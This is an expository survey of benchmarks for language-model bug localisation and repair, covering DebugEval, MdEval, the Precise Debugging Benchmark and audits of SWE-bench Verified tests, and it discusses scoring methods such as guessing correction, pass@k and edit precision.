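The corrected score is 76.5%. The same correction lowers the model's identification score from 50.2% to 33.6%. Repair scores need no correction, because a random change to a program hardly ever passes the tests. The formula is rough because it assumes that a model either can identify the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can rule out two of the four lines will guess right half the time, so its corrected score will still overstate how often it can identify the answer.

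### Why MdEval gives the opposite result

MdEval also has a localisation task with four options, and its identification task has 47. GPT-4o-mini took both benchmarks:

| Task | GPT-4o-mini on DebugEval | GPT-4o-mini on MdEval | GPT-4o on MdEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 82.4% | 36.8% | 56.1% |
| Identification | 50.2% | 20.9% | 24.2% |
| Repair | 66.6% | 65.3% | 67.5% |

The lower identification scores are unsurprising because the model must choose from 47 bug types, many of which overlap. The localisation scores are harder to explain. On DebugEval, GPT-4o-mini was better at locating bugs than at repairing them, but on MdEval it was far worse, with a localisation score of only about 16% after correction for guessing.

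MdEval's wider range of languages isn't the reason. In the three languages that DebugEval also covers, GPT-4o-mini located 44.3% of the bugs in Python, 36.7% in Java and only 25.8%, about what guessing would achieve, in C++.

The design of the tests probably affects scores on locating bugs more than the weakness suggested by Liu and colleagues, that language models are bad at understanding positions in code. If that weakness were the main cause, GPT-4o-mini should have done badly on DebugEval too, but it did not.

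DebugEval's wrong options are random lines, which are often easy to dismiss. For `largest`, the wrong options might be `def largest(numbers):`, `best = numbers[0]` and `return best`. A model could pick the loop on line 3 because it is the only complicated option. The question would be harder if the comparison on line 4 were among the options.

DebugEval also uses different bugs for the two tasks. GPT-4 wrote the localisation bugs, and seven of their 15 types are syntax errors, such as an unclosed string, that can often be spotted from the line alone. The repair bugs are contestants' own mistakes. So the model may have scored higher on localisation only because those bugs were easier.

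MdEval is fairer in this respect, since all three of its tasks appear to use the same problems. But its repair prompt includes a description of what the program should do, while the localisation task, as Liu and colleagues define it, provides only the faulty program and the four snippets. A model can use the description to write a correct program without finding the bug, as happened with the contest programs that Stoica and colleagues studied.

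Neither benchmark's results distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show whether locating a bug is easier than repairing it. The answer also depends on the model. Even on DebugEval, GPT-3.5 repaired 57.2% of the bugs but located only 46.9%, or about 29% after correcting for guessing.

### Answer habits

DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B answered "logic error" for almost every bug in DebugEval, so it correctly identified more than 99% of the logic errors but at most 3.2% of any other type in any language. Because the benchmark's four bug types are equally common, the model's overall accuracy was 26.2%, about the same as guessing. Answering the same way, it would have scored about 50% if half the bugs had been logic errors.

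Other models overused or avoided different answers. Llama 3 8B never answered "syntax error". After Yang and colleagues trained it on debugging exercises, it answered "multiple errors" 76.1% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 36.6% to 33.8%. Even DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a much stronger model, answered "reference error" only 7.2% of the time. A quarter of the programs had a reference error, so it identified at most about 29% of them.

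In recognition tasks, a model may tend to choose whichever program comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of the code. In DebugEval, Yang and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25% on average. Llama 2 7B scored 1.6%, presumably because it either chose the same position nearly every time or often failed to give a valid answer. If each pair had been shown only once, always choosing the same position would have scored about 50%.

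MdEval showed each pair once, in random order, in a side experiment on recognition. The smaller open models scored around 50%, no better than guessing, while the leading closed models reached about 90%.

A model can also lose points by answering in the wrong format. On MdEval's localisation task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.0%, although choosing at random would have earned 25%. DeepSeek-Coder 33B scored 17.8%, yet it repaired 57.7% of the bugs. Liu and colleagues found that small models often didn't follow the required answer format. Correcting Llama's score for guessing gives −24%, which makes no sense as a measure of knowledge. A score well below chance is usually a reason to check the raw answers.

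### What a repair score leaves out

Even allowing for these habits, the smaller tasks can reveal differences that repair scores don't show. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B repaired 40.6% of DebugEval's bugs, and Llama 3 8B repaired 29.6%. But Llama located twice as many bugs as DeepSeek-Coder, and chose the faulty program in 74.9% of pairs, compared with 20.3%. Someone choosing a model to review code by repair scores alone would have picked DeepSeek-Coder, the worse model for that job.

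Part of that difference probably comes from how well models answer multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder on about 25,000 debugging exercises, including many in the same formats as the test. Its recognition score rose from 20.3% to 71.3%, while its repair score rose only from 40.6% to 49.5%. Before this training, the model may have been better at recognizing bugs than its score indicated.

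Recognition can also test for false alarms, which matter a lot to a programmer who uses a model to check new code. Repair benchmarks don't test for them because every program is faulty, so a model never loses points for "fixing" correct code. Choosing between two programs doesn't test for them either, because the task guarantees that one of them is faulty. Testing for false alarms requires a format like that of RTLReviewBench, where the model judges one hardware module at a time and some of the modules are correct. The share of faulty programs also matters in that format, because if 90% are faulty, a model can score 90% by rejecting everything.

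### Finding the lines without options

A programmer looking for a bug doesn't get four lines to choose from. Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, gave four models a whole Java file and asked them to list the faulty lines. They used 163 inserted bugs from HumanEval-Java and 395 real ones from Defects4J, and asked about each bug 13 times. The table shows how often a single answer was an exact match:

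| Model | HumanEval-Java | Defects4J, code only | Defects4J, with the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.9% | 4.6% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.2% | 1.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 46.0% | 3.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 37.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% |

The low scores in the middle column are weak evidence about the models' ability, because a file from a real project may run to thousands of lines, and without a bug report or a failing test there may be no way to tell which behaviour somebody complained about. Scores were much higher with the bug report, although no model came close to its score on the short programs.

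Exact match is also strict when a fix changes many lines. With the bug report, Gemini found the exact set at least once in ten attempts for 46.1% of files with one faulty line, 11.2% of those with two, and none of those with four or more. But on average, 40.9% of the lines it listed were faulty, and it found 32.6% of the faulty lines, which might still help a person decide where to start reading. When given only the code, Gemini had an F1 score of 11.3%, compared with 1.4% on the same project files for PMD, a checker that uses fixed rules to look for suspicious patterns.

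Telling the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. GPT-4.1 mini's exact-match rate on HumanEval-Java fell from 46.0% to 22.4%, while DeepSeek-V3's on Defects4J rose from 9.6% to 14.6%.

The repeated questions also show that consistent answers can be wrong. For the typical HumanEval-Java bug, GPT-4.1 mini listed the same lines all 13 times, but fewer than half its answers were right. (Xiao and colleagues use "Top@5" to mean at least one exact match in five separate attempts. Elsewhere, top-5 usually means the first five suspects in one ranking.)

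### Near the ceiling on short programs

Newer models locate nearly every bug in short, well-specified programs. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) inserted 610 single-line bugs into 144 Python solutions to LeetCode problems. The bugs included off-by-one errors like the one in `largest`, wrong operators and wrong variables. The model received the problem description and the faulty program, but no tests, and had to name one line as the faulty one. The programs were typically about 13 lines long, so a random guess would be right about one time in 13.

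In October 2026, without running any code, OpenAI's Luna 6 located 98.2% of the bugs, Qwen 3.8 located 98.8% and OpenAI's Sol 6.1 located 99.9%. A benchmark of this kind can no longer separate the best models. Much of the difference between these figures and the 38% to 53% from HumanEval-Java a year earlier comes from the task. Daxerer and colleagues told the models what each program should do and that it had exactly one bug, whereas Xiao and colleagues gave only the code and included bugs on several lines.

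The models might also have memorized the LeetCode solutions. To check how much the models relied on familiar code, Daxerer and colleagues rewrote the programs in five ways without changing what the code did. Accuracy barely fell for Luna 6 (to 96.7%) and Qwen 3.8 (to 97.9%), and stayed at 99.9% for Sol 6.1. Renaming variables or adding useless code made almost no difference.

Most of the loss came from rewrites that restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negations, such as `not (not x > best)`. In about 70% of the new mistakes, the model blamed one of these conditions, although they made up less than 8% of the lines. The models had been told that somebody had planted a bug, and a double negation looks planted. So a drop in accuracy on rewritten code doesn't necessarily mean that a model had memorised the original. The test can't rule out memorisation either, because the rewritten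 programs still solve familiar problems.

The scoring rule affected scores more than most of the rewrites did. Some rewrites split a faulty statement over several lines, and Daxerer and colleagues accepted any of those lines as an answer. If they had accepted only the line with the wrong expression, Luna 6's score on the rewritten programs would have dropped from 96.7% to 89.4%. They checked 135 answers that named another line of the same statement, and the explanation described the right bug in 133, so the stricter rule would mostly have rejected correct diagnoses.

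The models had little need for a debugger, a tool that runs a program one step at a time. When Daxerer and colleagues urged the models to gather evidence with one, accuracy on the rewritten programs rose by 2.1 percentage points for Luna 6 and 1.3 for Qwen 3.8, but the models used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. When the tools were optional, the models kept most of the gain but used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. They usually ran the program on a few inputs or just read the code instead.

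These results provide little evidence about large projects, vague bug reports or faults that involve several statements. In a large project, finding the right file may be most of the work.

### Does the location help a model repair the bug?

Researchers have long treated localisation as the first step of repair, which suggests that a model should repair more bugs if told where they are. Liu and colleagues tested this with MdEval by giving models the faulty code without a description of the problem, and in one version adding the location of the bug. The models repaired a significantly larger share of bugs when given the location.

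An agent working in a whole project, by contrast, can search for the fault itself. *From Finding to Fixing* (October 2026) covers 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 854 bugs from Defects4J. The researchers ran an agent on each one with and without suggestions from recent localisation methods, such as LocAgent, which has a model search a map of the connections between a project's functions and classes. They used three methods for each of the two benchmarks and three models to do the repairs, which made 18 comparisons.

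The suggestions didn't bring the improvement that better localisation should. The share of bugs repaired fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons, with changes ranging from −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points. None of the changes was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, so this isn't strong evidence of harm.

Without help, the agents opened a correct file, meaning one that the reference fix changes, in 88.6% to 99.4% of cases. With suggestions, they reached one slightly sooner but about as often. Wrong suggestions sent them to the wrong file at first, but in 13 of the 18 comparisons, more than half of the misled runs later reached a correct one.

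Good localisation and successful repair also often go together because bugs that are easy to find are evidently easier to fix. On Defects4J, the localisation method AutoFL ranked a faulty method first for 538 bugs and missed the faulty methods entirely for 216. Without seeing any localisation suggestions, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 79.2% of the first group and 63.0% of the second. A study that only compared repair rates after good and bad localisation would wrongly attribute this difference to the suggestions.

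Localisation methods also use tokens. Their suggestions reduced the tokens used for repair in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but when the tokens used to produce the suggestions were included, the total rose in 13 and more than doubled in the worst case.

#### Perfect locations

Current localisation methods make mistakes, so the researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Luna the true locations, taken from the reference fixes. In other runs, they gave it an explanation of the bug's cause. The table shows the share of tasks it resolved. The issues in SWE-bench Multimodal include images, and the Pro column covers only 221 bug fixes.

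| What the agent received | Verified | Verified, location clues removed | Multimodal | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 73.4% | 68.4% | 33.3% | 50.2% |
| The right files | 74.2% | 72.4% | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| The right functions or classes | 76.2% | 73.0% | 35.2% | 53.8% |
| The cause | 77.8% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 52.9% |
| The right functions or classes and the cause | 80.0% | 81.4% | 42.1% | 52.9% |

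Even perfect locations added only 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points. They helped most when the researchers had removed the names of files and functions from the issues. This fits Liu and colleagues' result, since models that receive only faulty code have few clues. The locations also reduced the tokens used for repair by 11% to 39%, which may be reason enough to provide them.

Knowing the cause of a bug helped the agent more than knowing its location, except on SWE-Bench Pro. However, a model wrote the explanations of the cause after seeing the reference fix. It was told not to reveal the fix, but a good explanation of why code is wrong often implies how to correct it. The agent also attempted each task only once under each condition, and a difference of one percentage point on Verified is only five tasks.

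Most of the remaining failures therefore have some cause other than not finding the code. Even with the right functions, the agent left nearly a quarter of the Verified tasks unresolved. Localisation benchmarks can't explain those failures, and a method that ranks higher on these benchmarks may not help an agent that can already find the relevant code.

Few developers of localisation methods check for this. Of 12 recent methods that the researchers reviewed, six were published without any test of repair, four were tested only in a fixed sequence of steps, and two, GraphLocator and SHERLOC, were tested on agents that search for themselves. SHERLOC's developers report an improvement on average, but not for every combination of agent and model. SHERLOC also passes on its findings about the bug's cause, which may be why it did better.

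### When there is no single right place

Most localisation scores assume that the right answer is the code that the reference fix changed. This works badly when the bug is an omission. If `largest` lacked its `return` line, no existing line would be wrong, and a model could reasonably point to the end of the loop or the top of the function. *From Finding to Fixing* reports that the reference fix adds lines without changing or removing any for 20.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 28.8% of the bugs in Defects4J. DebugEval avoids the problem by leaving these bugs out, which makes the benchmark less representative.

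A bug can also have several good fixes in different places. The researchers compared the same model's successful repairs of the same bug across different runs. The repairs changed different lines in 39.3% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 44.7% on Defects4J, and different files in about one case in ten. Some of these repairs may be wrong despite passing the tests, but a model that points to a good place to fix a bug will often get no credit because the original developer fixed it somewhere else.

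## Repairing a bug and scoring the repair

Most published scores are for repair, and they depend heavily on what the model is given and what counts as a successful repair. In tests by Campos and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini repaired 10% of 400 bugs when given only the faulty function, and 45% when also given the failing tests and their error messages.

### What the model receives

| What the model receives | What it still has to work out | Example |
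|---|---|---|
| The faulty code alone | What the code is for and how it goes wrong | The first setting that Farzandway and Ghassemi tried on Codeflaws |
| The code and a problem statement | Where the code departs from the statement | MdEval's repair task |
| The code, failing tests and error messages | What causes the failure | RepairBench |
| An issue, the whole project, and tools to search it and run code | Which code matters, and often how to reproduce the failure | SWE-bench with a current agent |

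Campos and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. Averaged over the four languages in their study, the models repaired these shares in one attempt:

| Model | Function alone | Function with the faulty lines marked | Function with failing tests and error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 10% | 17% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12% | 18% | 39% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled version | 12% | 14% | 37% |
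| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 16% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12% | 15% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder | 7% | 9% | 21% |

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the differences between columns are more useful than the percentages. Failing tests helped every model far more than marked lines did. A function from a large project rarely shows what the rest of the program requires of it, whereas a failing test gives at least one input with the required result. As with Codeflaws, though, a model may fit its code to the tests it has seen.

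### When error messages help

Tian and colleagues found with DebugBench in 2024 that error messages helped models fix syntax and reference errors but not logic errors. Adnan and Kuhn (2026) offer an explanation in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*. A crash usually happens close to the fault. If `largest` ended with `return Best`, Python would stop at that line and report an unknown name. The extra `- 1` is valid Python, so the function runs to the end and returns 5 instead of 9. The error message then points to the line of the test that compared the two numbers, wherever the fault is.

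Adnan and Kuhn also explain this in terms of information. Identifying one faulty line among 32 equally likely ones takes five bits, but a pass-or-fail result alone provides at most one.

An execution trace, a record of the values that variables took during a run, can provide more. Adnan and Kuhn write these values into the program as comments. For `largest` and the list [3, 5, 9], the result would look roughly like this:

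```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]                       # best = 3
    for i in range(1, len(numbers) - 1):    # i = 1
        if numbers[i] > best:
            best = numbers[i]               # best = 5
    return best
```

The comment on the loop shows that `i` only ever had the value 1, so the loop never reached the last number.

To test whether traces help, Adnan and Kuhn had four Qwen2.5 models write Python programs and then gave each model up to five chances to repair its own failures from error messages. Most of the programs that still failed gave wrong results rather than crashing. For these, they compared two ways to use up to six more calls to the model. The model could start again and repair its new program using traces, or it could write six new programs without feedback.

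| Source of the exercises | Remaining failures, all four models | Solved with traces | Solved with six new programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 29.5% | 22.4% |
| HumanEval | 40 | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 4.9% | 6.5% |

(The abstract gives 26.7% for traces on BigCodeBench, but the counts for the four models add up to 299 of 1,014.)

Traces helped on BigCodeBench, where the exercises mostly involve using software libraries, but not on LiveCodeBench's contest problems. Some of the LiveCodeBench programs failed only hidden tests, which had no traces, but traces brought almost no gain on the visible tests either. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that the models had often chosen a wrong algorithm, in which case a trace only shows that algorithm running. They didn't check the causes of the failures, and they ran each test once, with a single family of models from 2024.

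Much of the apparent success at debugging in such experiments may come from having more attempts. Six new programs solved more than a fifth of the BigCodeBench tasks that the repair loop had failed to solve. A study that only compared the loop with and without extra attempts would have attributed all of those solutions to the feedback.

*DebugRepair* describes a system in which the model adds print statements to the faulty function and reads the output. Six models fixed 48.4% more bugs on average with the system than without it, though the system also trims the failing test and allows repeated attempts. Wu and Wu (2026) warn in *From Guessing to Seeing* that a single model reading traces tends to settle on one explanation and write a patch that passes the tests by coincidence. In their system, several agents check each other's patches.

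### Several attempts and pass@k

Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers often request several repairs for each bug. Suppose that a model makes n attempts and c of them pass the tests. The measure pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) of these contain only failures, so

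pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With ten attempts of which three pass,

- pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 30%;
- pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 91.7%.

If fewer than k attempts fail, every choice of k attempts includes a success, so pass@k is 100%. The benchmark's score is the average pass@k over its bug instances.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@5 scores. A model that always repairs the same 30% of the bugs scores 30% on both. A model that repairs each bug in three of ten attempts scores 30% on pass@1 and 91.7% on pass@5. The second model is more useful to someone who can recognise a good repair, for instance by running tests, but no more useful to someone who has to accept the first answer.

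Tian and colleagues allowed up to nine attempts at DebugBench's logic errors and saw most of the improvement within the first four. Mixing models can also help. Campos and colleagues included failing tests in the prompt and combined the best model for each language with each of the next four. In 14 of 16 cases, they found a mixture with a higher pass@5 than the best model alone. In JavaScript, pass@5 rose from 68.0% to 71.7%.

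### Plausible patches and correct ones

The easiest way to score a repair is to compare its text with the reference fix, but this rejects many correct alternatives. Ye and colleagues ran five repair tools from before the era of language models on QuixBugs and judged 31 of the resulting patches correct, but only three of those were identical to the reference fix. In a sorting program, for example, the reference fix changes a condition to `else if (x >= pivot)`, while one tool wrote a plain `else`. An earlier branch already handles every x smaller than `pivot`, so the two versions do the same thing.

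Tests accept such alternatives, but they also accept wrong patches that happen to pass. The tools produced 64 plausible patches in total, and 33 of them were incorrect. Ye and colleagues used three methods to find these:

- **Generated tests.** A tool called EvoSuite wrote new tests from the correct version of each program, and 29 patches failed at least one.
- **Random inputs.** They ran each patched program and the correct version on 300 random inputs, which exposed 17 patches.
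- **Reading the code.** They compared each patch with the correct version by hand and found all 33, including one that both automatic methods had missed.

Both automatic methods need a correct version of the program, which benchmarks include but a programmer fixing a new bug doesn't have. Reading patches by hand is too slow for large studies. Campos and colleagues generated about 195,000 patches, so they counted any plausible patch as a success, citing research that found a strong correlation between passing the tests and being correct.

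Human judgement can also be too strict. *DebugRepair* describes a Java function in Defects4J that turns a number into a shade of grey. The function first limits the number to an allowed range, but then calculates the shade from the original number, so it can crash. The reference fix uses the limited number. A model instead limited the shade after calculating it, which *DebugRepair* classes as plausible but incorrect because it hides the symptom. But the shade rises in a straight line from 0 to 255 across the allowed range. If the model limited the shade to those values, its patch and the reference fix return the same shade for every input. The patch would then be correct under DebugBench's definition, which considers only inputs and outputs.

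### Repairing code or writing it again

Stoica and colleagues tested models on contest problems and found that they usually did better writing a program from scratch than repairing a faulty one. A repair score on a snippet-level benchmark that includes a problem statement may therefore reflect skill at writing code more than at debugging.

Tian and colleagues also compared repairing programs with writing them, using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the problems in DebugBench. Repairing syntax and reference errors was generally easier than writing the whole program, but repairing logic errors or several bugs at once could be at least as hard.

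They also used the phi coefficient to check whether the models succeeded at both tasks on the same problems. Phi is 0 when success at one task is unrelated to success at the other, and 1 when the two always coincide. It was positive for both models in all four bug categories, ranging from 0.115 for GPT-4 on reference errors to 0.353 for GPT-4 on logic errors.

Even at the highest phi, 0.353, repairing a program and solving the problem from scratch are only loosely related. GPT-4 repaired 70% of the logic errors. If it also solved 70% of those problems from scratch, that phi would mean that it repaired about 81% of the bugs in problems it could solve and 45% of the bugs in problems it couldn't. So the faulty program probably helped, since it is mostly correct. A positive phi also doesn't prove that the model was rewriting programs, because a hard problem makes both tasks harder. The published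 prompt has only a placeholder for the "bug instance", so it is unclear whether the models saw the problem statement during repair.

Rewarding models for keeping the original code can discourage rewriting, but it can also reduce the number of correct repairs. On the bugs with the smallest human fixes, Stoica and colleagues' optimised prompt raised the similarity of GPT-5.1's repairs, relative to the human ones, from 0.83 to 0.93, while the share of correct programs fell from 95% to 90%.

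### Scoring the edits

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, first released in April 2026, scores a model's edits as well as whether the repaired program passes its tests. To make the main set, PDB-Single, the researchers started with working programs from BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. They had three models insert, delete or replace one line at a time, and kept a change only if it made a test fail. They then combined up to four of these bugs in one program, at least three lines apart so that they would be unlikely to affect each other. After trying nine models on 7,589 of these programs, the researchers removed the 1,838 that at least seven models had repaired perfectly, which left 5,751.

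A second set, PDB-Wild, has 484 programs with bugs that span several adjacent lines. Of these, 228 are files from the projects used in SWE-smith.

Suppose that a program has k bugs, the reference fix for bug i changes eᵢ lines, and the model changes m lines in total. To check each bug separately, a script combines the model's edits for that bug with the reference fixes for all the others and runs the tests. Let pᵢ be 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Then

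precision = (p₁e₁ + … + pₖeₖ) / m

recall = (p₁ + … + pₖ) / k.

Suppose a model corrects line 3 of `largest` but also renames `best` to `biggest`, which changes lines 2, 4, 5 and 6. The function now passes its tests and recall is 100%, but only one of the five changed lines was necessary, so precision is 20%. A model that fixes two of three bugs and changes nothing else gets 100% precision and 67% recall, although the program still fails its tests.

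The published scores allow some slack. If a model's fix really needs one or two more lines than the reference fix, those lines count as necessary. These are some of the results:

| Set | Model | Precision | Recall | Programs that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-Single | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| PDB-Single | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| PDB-Single | GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
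| PDB-Single | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| PDB-Wild | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| PDB-Wild | GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| PDB-Wild | Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed the tests most often on PDB-Single but had the second-lowest precision of the nine models, ahead of only GPT-5.1-Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 might have had an advantage on PDB-Wild because it had inserted the bugs in the SWE-smith files.

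All these prompts told the models to change as little as possible. When the researchers left that instruction out, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. Precision on this benchmark therefore depends partly on how well a model follows that instruction. Letting models revise their repairs, or see the tests and error messages, raised the share of programs that passed but not precision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached only about 50% precision.

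The researchers also inspected repairs that passed the tests and fixed every bug but had imperfect precision. Of these, 66.8% changed correct code elsewhere in the program, and 9.8% added needless safety checks. Another 7.8% rewrote the whole program, so complete rewrites are much rarer than the low precision scores might suggest. The researchers also found that 1.9% lost precision because they fixed real bugs that the reference solution had missed.

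Extra edits make a patch slower to review and can cause new faults. Among the failed repairs that contained some correct edits, 39.2% had fixed every inserted bug but broken something else.

Whether the same pattern holds for natural bugs is less certain. The researchers ran two tests using DebugBench, but GPT-4 had inserted the DebugBench bugs, so neither test included any natural ones. In the first, they scored three models on 40 DebugBench programs and again found that GPT-5.1-Codex passed most often and had the lowest precision. In the second, they showed programmers bugs from both benchmarks and asked which were natural. The programmers were right 55% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, and the researchers conclude from this that their own bugs are hard to tell from natural ones.

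Training may encourage unnecessary edits. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) reports that when the training reward depended only on correctness, a model repaired more programs but made larger and larger changes. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) tested models on 400 programs with known minimal fixes and found that even strong models such as GPT-5.5 made unnecessary edits. In their experiments, training models to make smaller edits carried over to new kinds of bug better with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, than with example fixes.

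### Whether the code and tests determine the repair

Precision and text match both rely on the reference fix being a good guide to what should change, but sometimes the code and tests allow several possible fixes. Mastora and Sullivan (2026), in *An Executable Benchmark for LLM-Based HLS Repair*, study this problem in high-level synthesis, where an engineer writes C or C++ and a tool turns it into a circuit design.

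Their benchmark, from October 2026, has 125 programs from three existing collections, each with one inserted bug. They kept a bug only if the original program passed its test and the faulty version failed, and discarded 75 candidates, mostly because the test couldn't detect the bug. Many of the programs have only one test input. An encryption program, for example, is tested only with a 128-bit key, so a patch could break encryption with longer keys and still pass.

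Each model received the source file without the tests and made five attempts. Mastora and Sullivan measured "solution multiplicity", the number of different patches divided by the number of attempts. They call a bug instance underconstrained for a model if its multiplicity is at least 0.8 and no attempt passes.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | Average multiplicity | "Underconstrained" instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
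| GPT-4o-mini | 42.4% | 63.2% | 0.97 | 45 or 46 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0.95 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 78.4% | 0.77 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 78.4% | 0.31 | 3 |

Long programs were the hardest. Opus repaired about 91% of the bugs in each of the two collections of short programs, but 44.9% in CHStone, whose files are about ten times as long. Mastora and Sullivan attribute the gap to size and complexity because the collections have the same types of bug. But the mix of types differs, since seven of the eight bit-shift bugs, the hardest type, are in CHStone.

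Multiplicity is a poor measure of whether the code and tests determine the repair. GPT-5.4 and Opus each failed all five attempts on 27 instances, yet 23 count as underconstrained for GPT-5.4 and only 3 for Opus, mainly because Opus tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Two patches also count as different if they differ by a single character other than spaces and line breaks, even in a comment. Five different failing patches are also little evidence that the test accepts too many, because it rejected all of them. Better evidence would be two patches that both pass the test but give different results on some other valid input, such as a longer encryption key.

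## Tests that reject correct repairs or accept wrong ones

SWE-bench and most of its successors judge repairs with tests that each project's developers wrote. Developers who fix a bug usually add a test to confirm that their fix works and to catch the bug if it returns. They know what their fix looks like, so the test can safely rely on its details. Suppose the programmer who corrected `largest` also moved the loop into a new function called `scan` and wrote a test that calls `scan` directly. The test is fine for the project, but in a benchmark it would fail any model that fixes the bug by just deleting the `- 1`.

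The problem statements have a similar weakness. OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues and pull requests to work with each other, often over long discussions. The issue may leave out something everybody had agreed on, and the model sees only the issue and the code.

OpenAI distinguishes four faults that can result:

| Fault | What is wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the developer's code that the prompt doesn't mention | Correct repairs fail |
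| Underspecified prompt | The tests require behaviour that the prompt leaves out and a programmer couldn't reasonably infer | Correct repairs fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of what the prompt asks for | Incomplete repairs pass |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | Repairs that follow the prompt fail |

### SWE-bench Verified

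In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these the tests were too strict, in 26 the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't describe, and 7 had other problems.

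The task pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. A user asks that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, take account of the types that programmers write next to their variables. The developer's fix includes a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing it:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
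```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, Python stops at this line and none of the tests in the file run. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks like this from the original SWE-bench.

The prompt for sympy-18199 is incomplete. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The prompt's issue reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developer's pull request fixed this issue and two others, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing solution correctly but failed the tests for the two issues the prompt didn't mention.

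The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because a model is more likely to fail tasks with unfair tests. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty, which would be the share if the other 362 were all sound. The audit also does little to find tests that accept wrong repairs, since o3 would probably have passed most tasks with such tests.

#### Other estimates

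Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had put the share of invalid tasks at only 5% to 10%. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. They meant to be strict. For example, they faulted one task because its tests check negative minutes while the issue mentions only negative hours. Their estimate is therefore probably lower than OpenAI's because OpenAI's team, which had far more people, looked more thoroughly.

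Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used language models to review all 500 tasks, which neither team did. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether every reasonable fix a competent developer might write from the issue would pass the fail-to-pass tests. If both models answered no, the task counted as overspecified. On tasks with a known answer, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

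One of the flagged tasks, django-16667, concerns a form that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't say what the code should return. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

The top 30 submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. This gap alone doesn't prove that the tests are unfair, because the flagged tasks could be harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude loosen the tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Of these, 61% passed the loosened tests.

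Some of those patches are surely wrong, because loosening a test can let wrong patches pass as well as correct ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected missed a case related to the reported bug. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points, to each leading submission's score, but the real effect is smaller.

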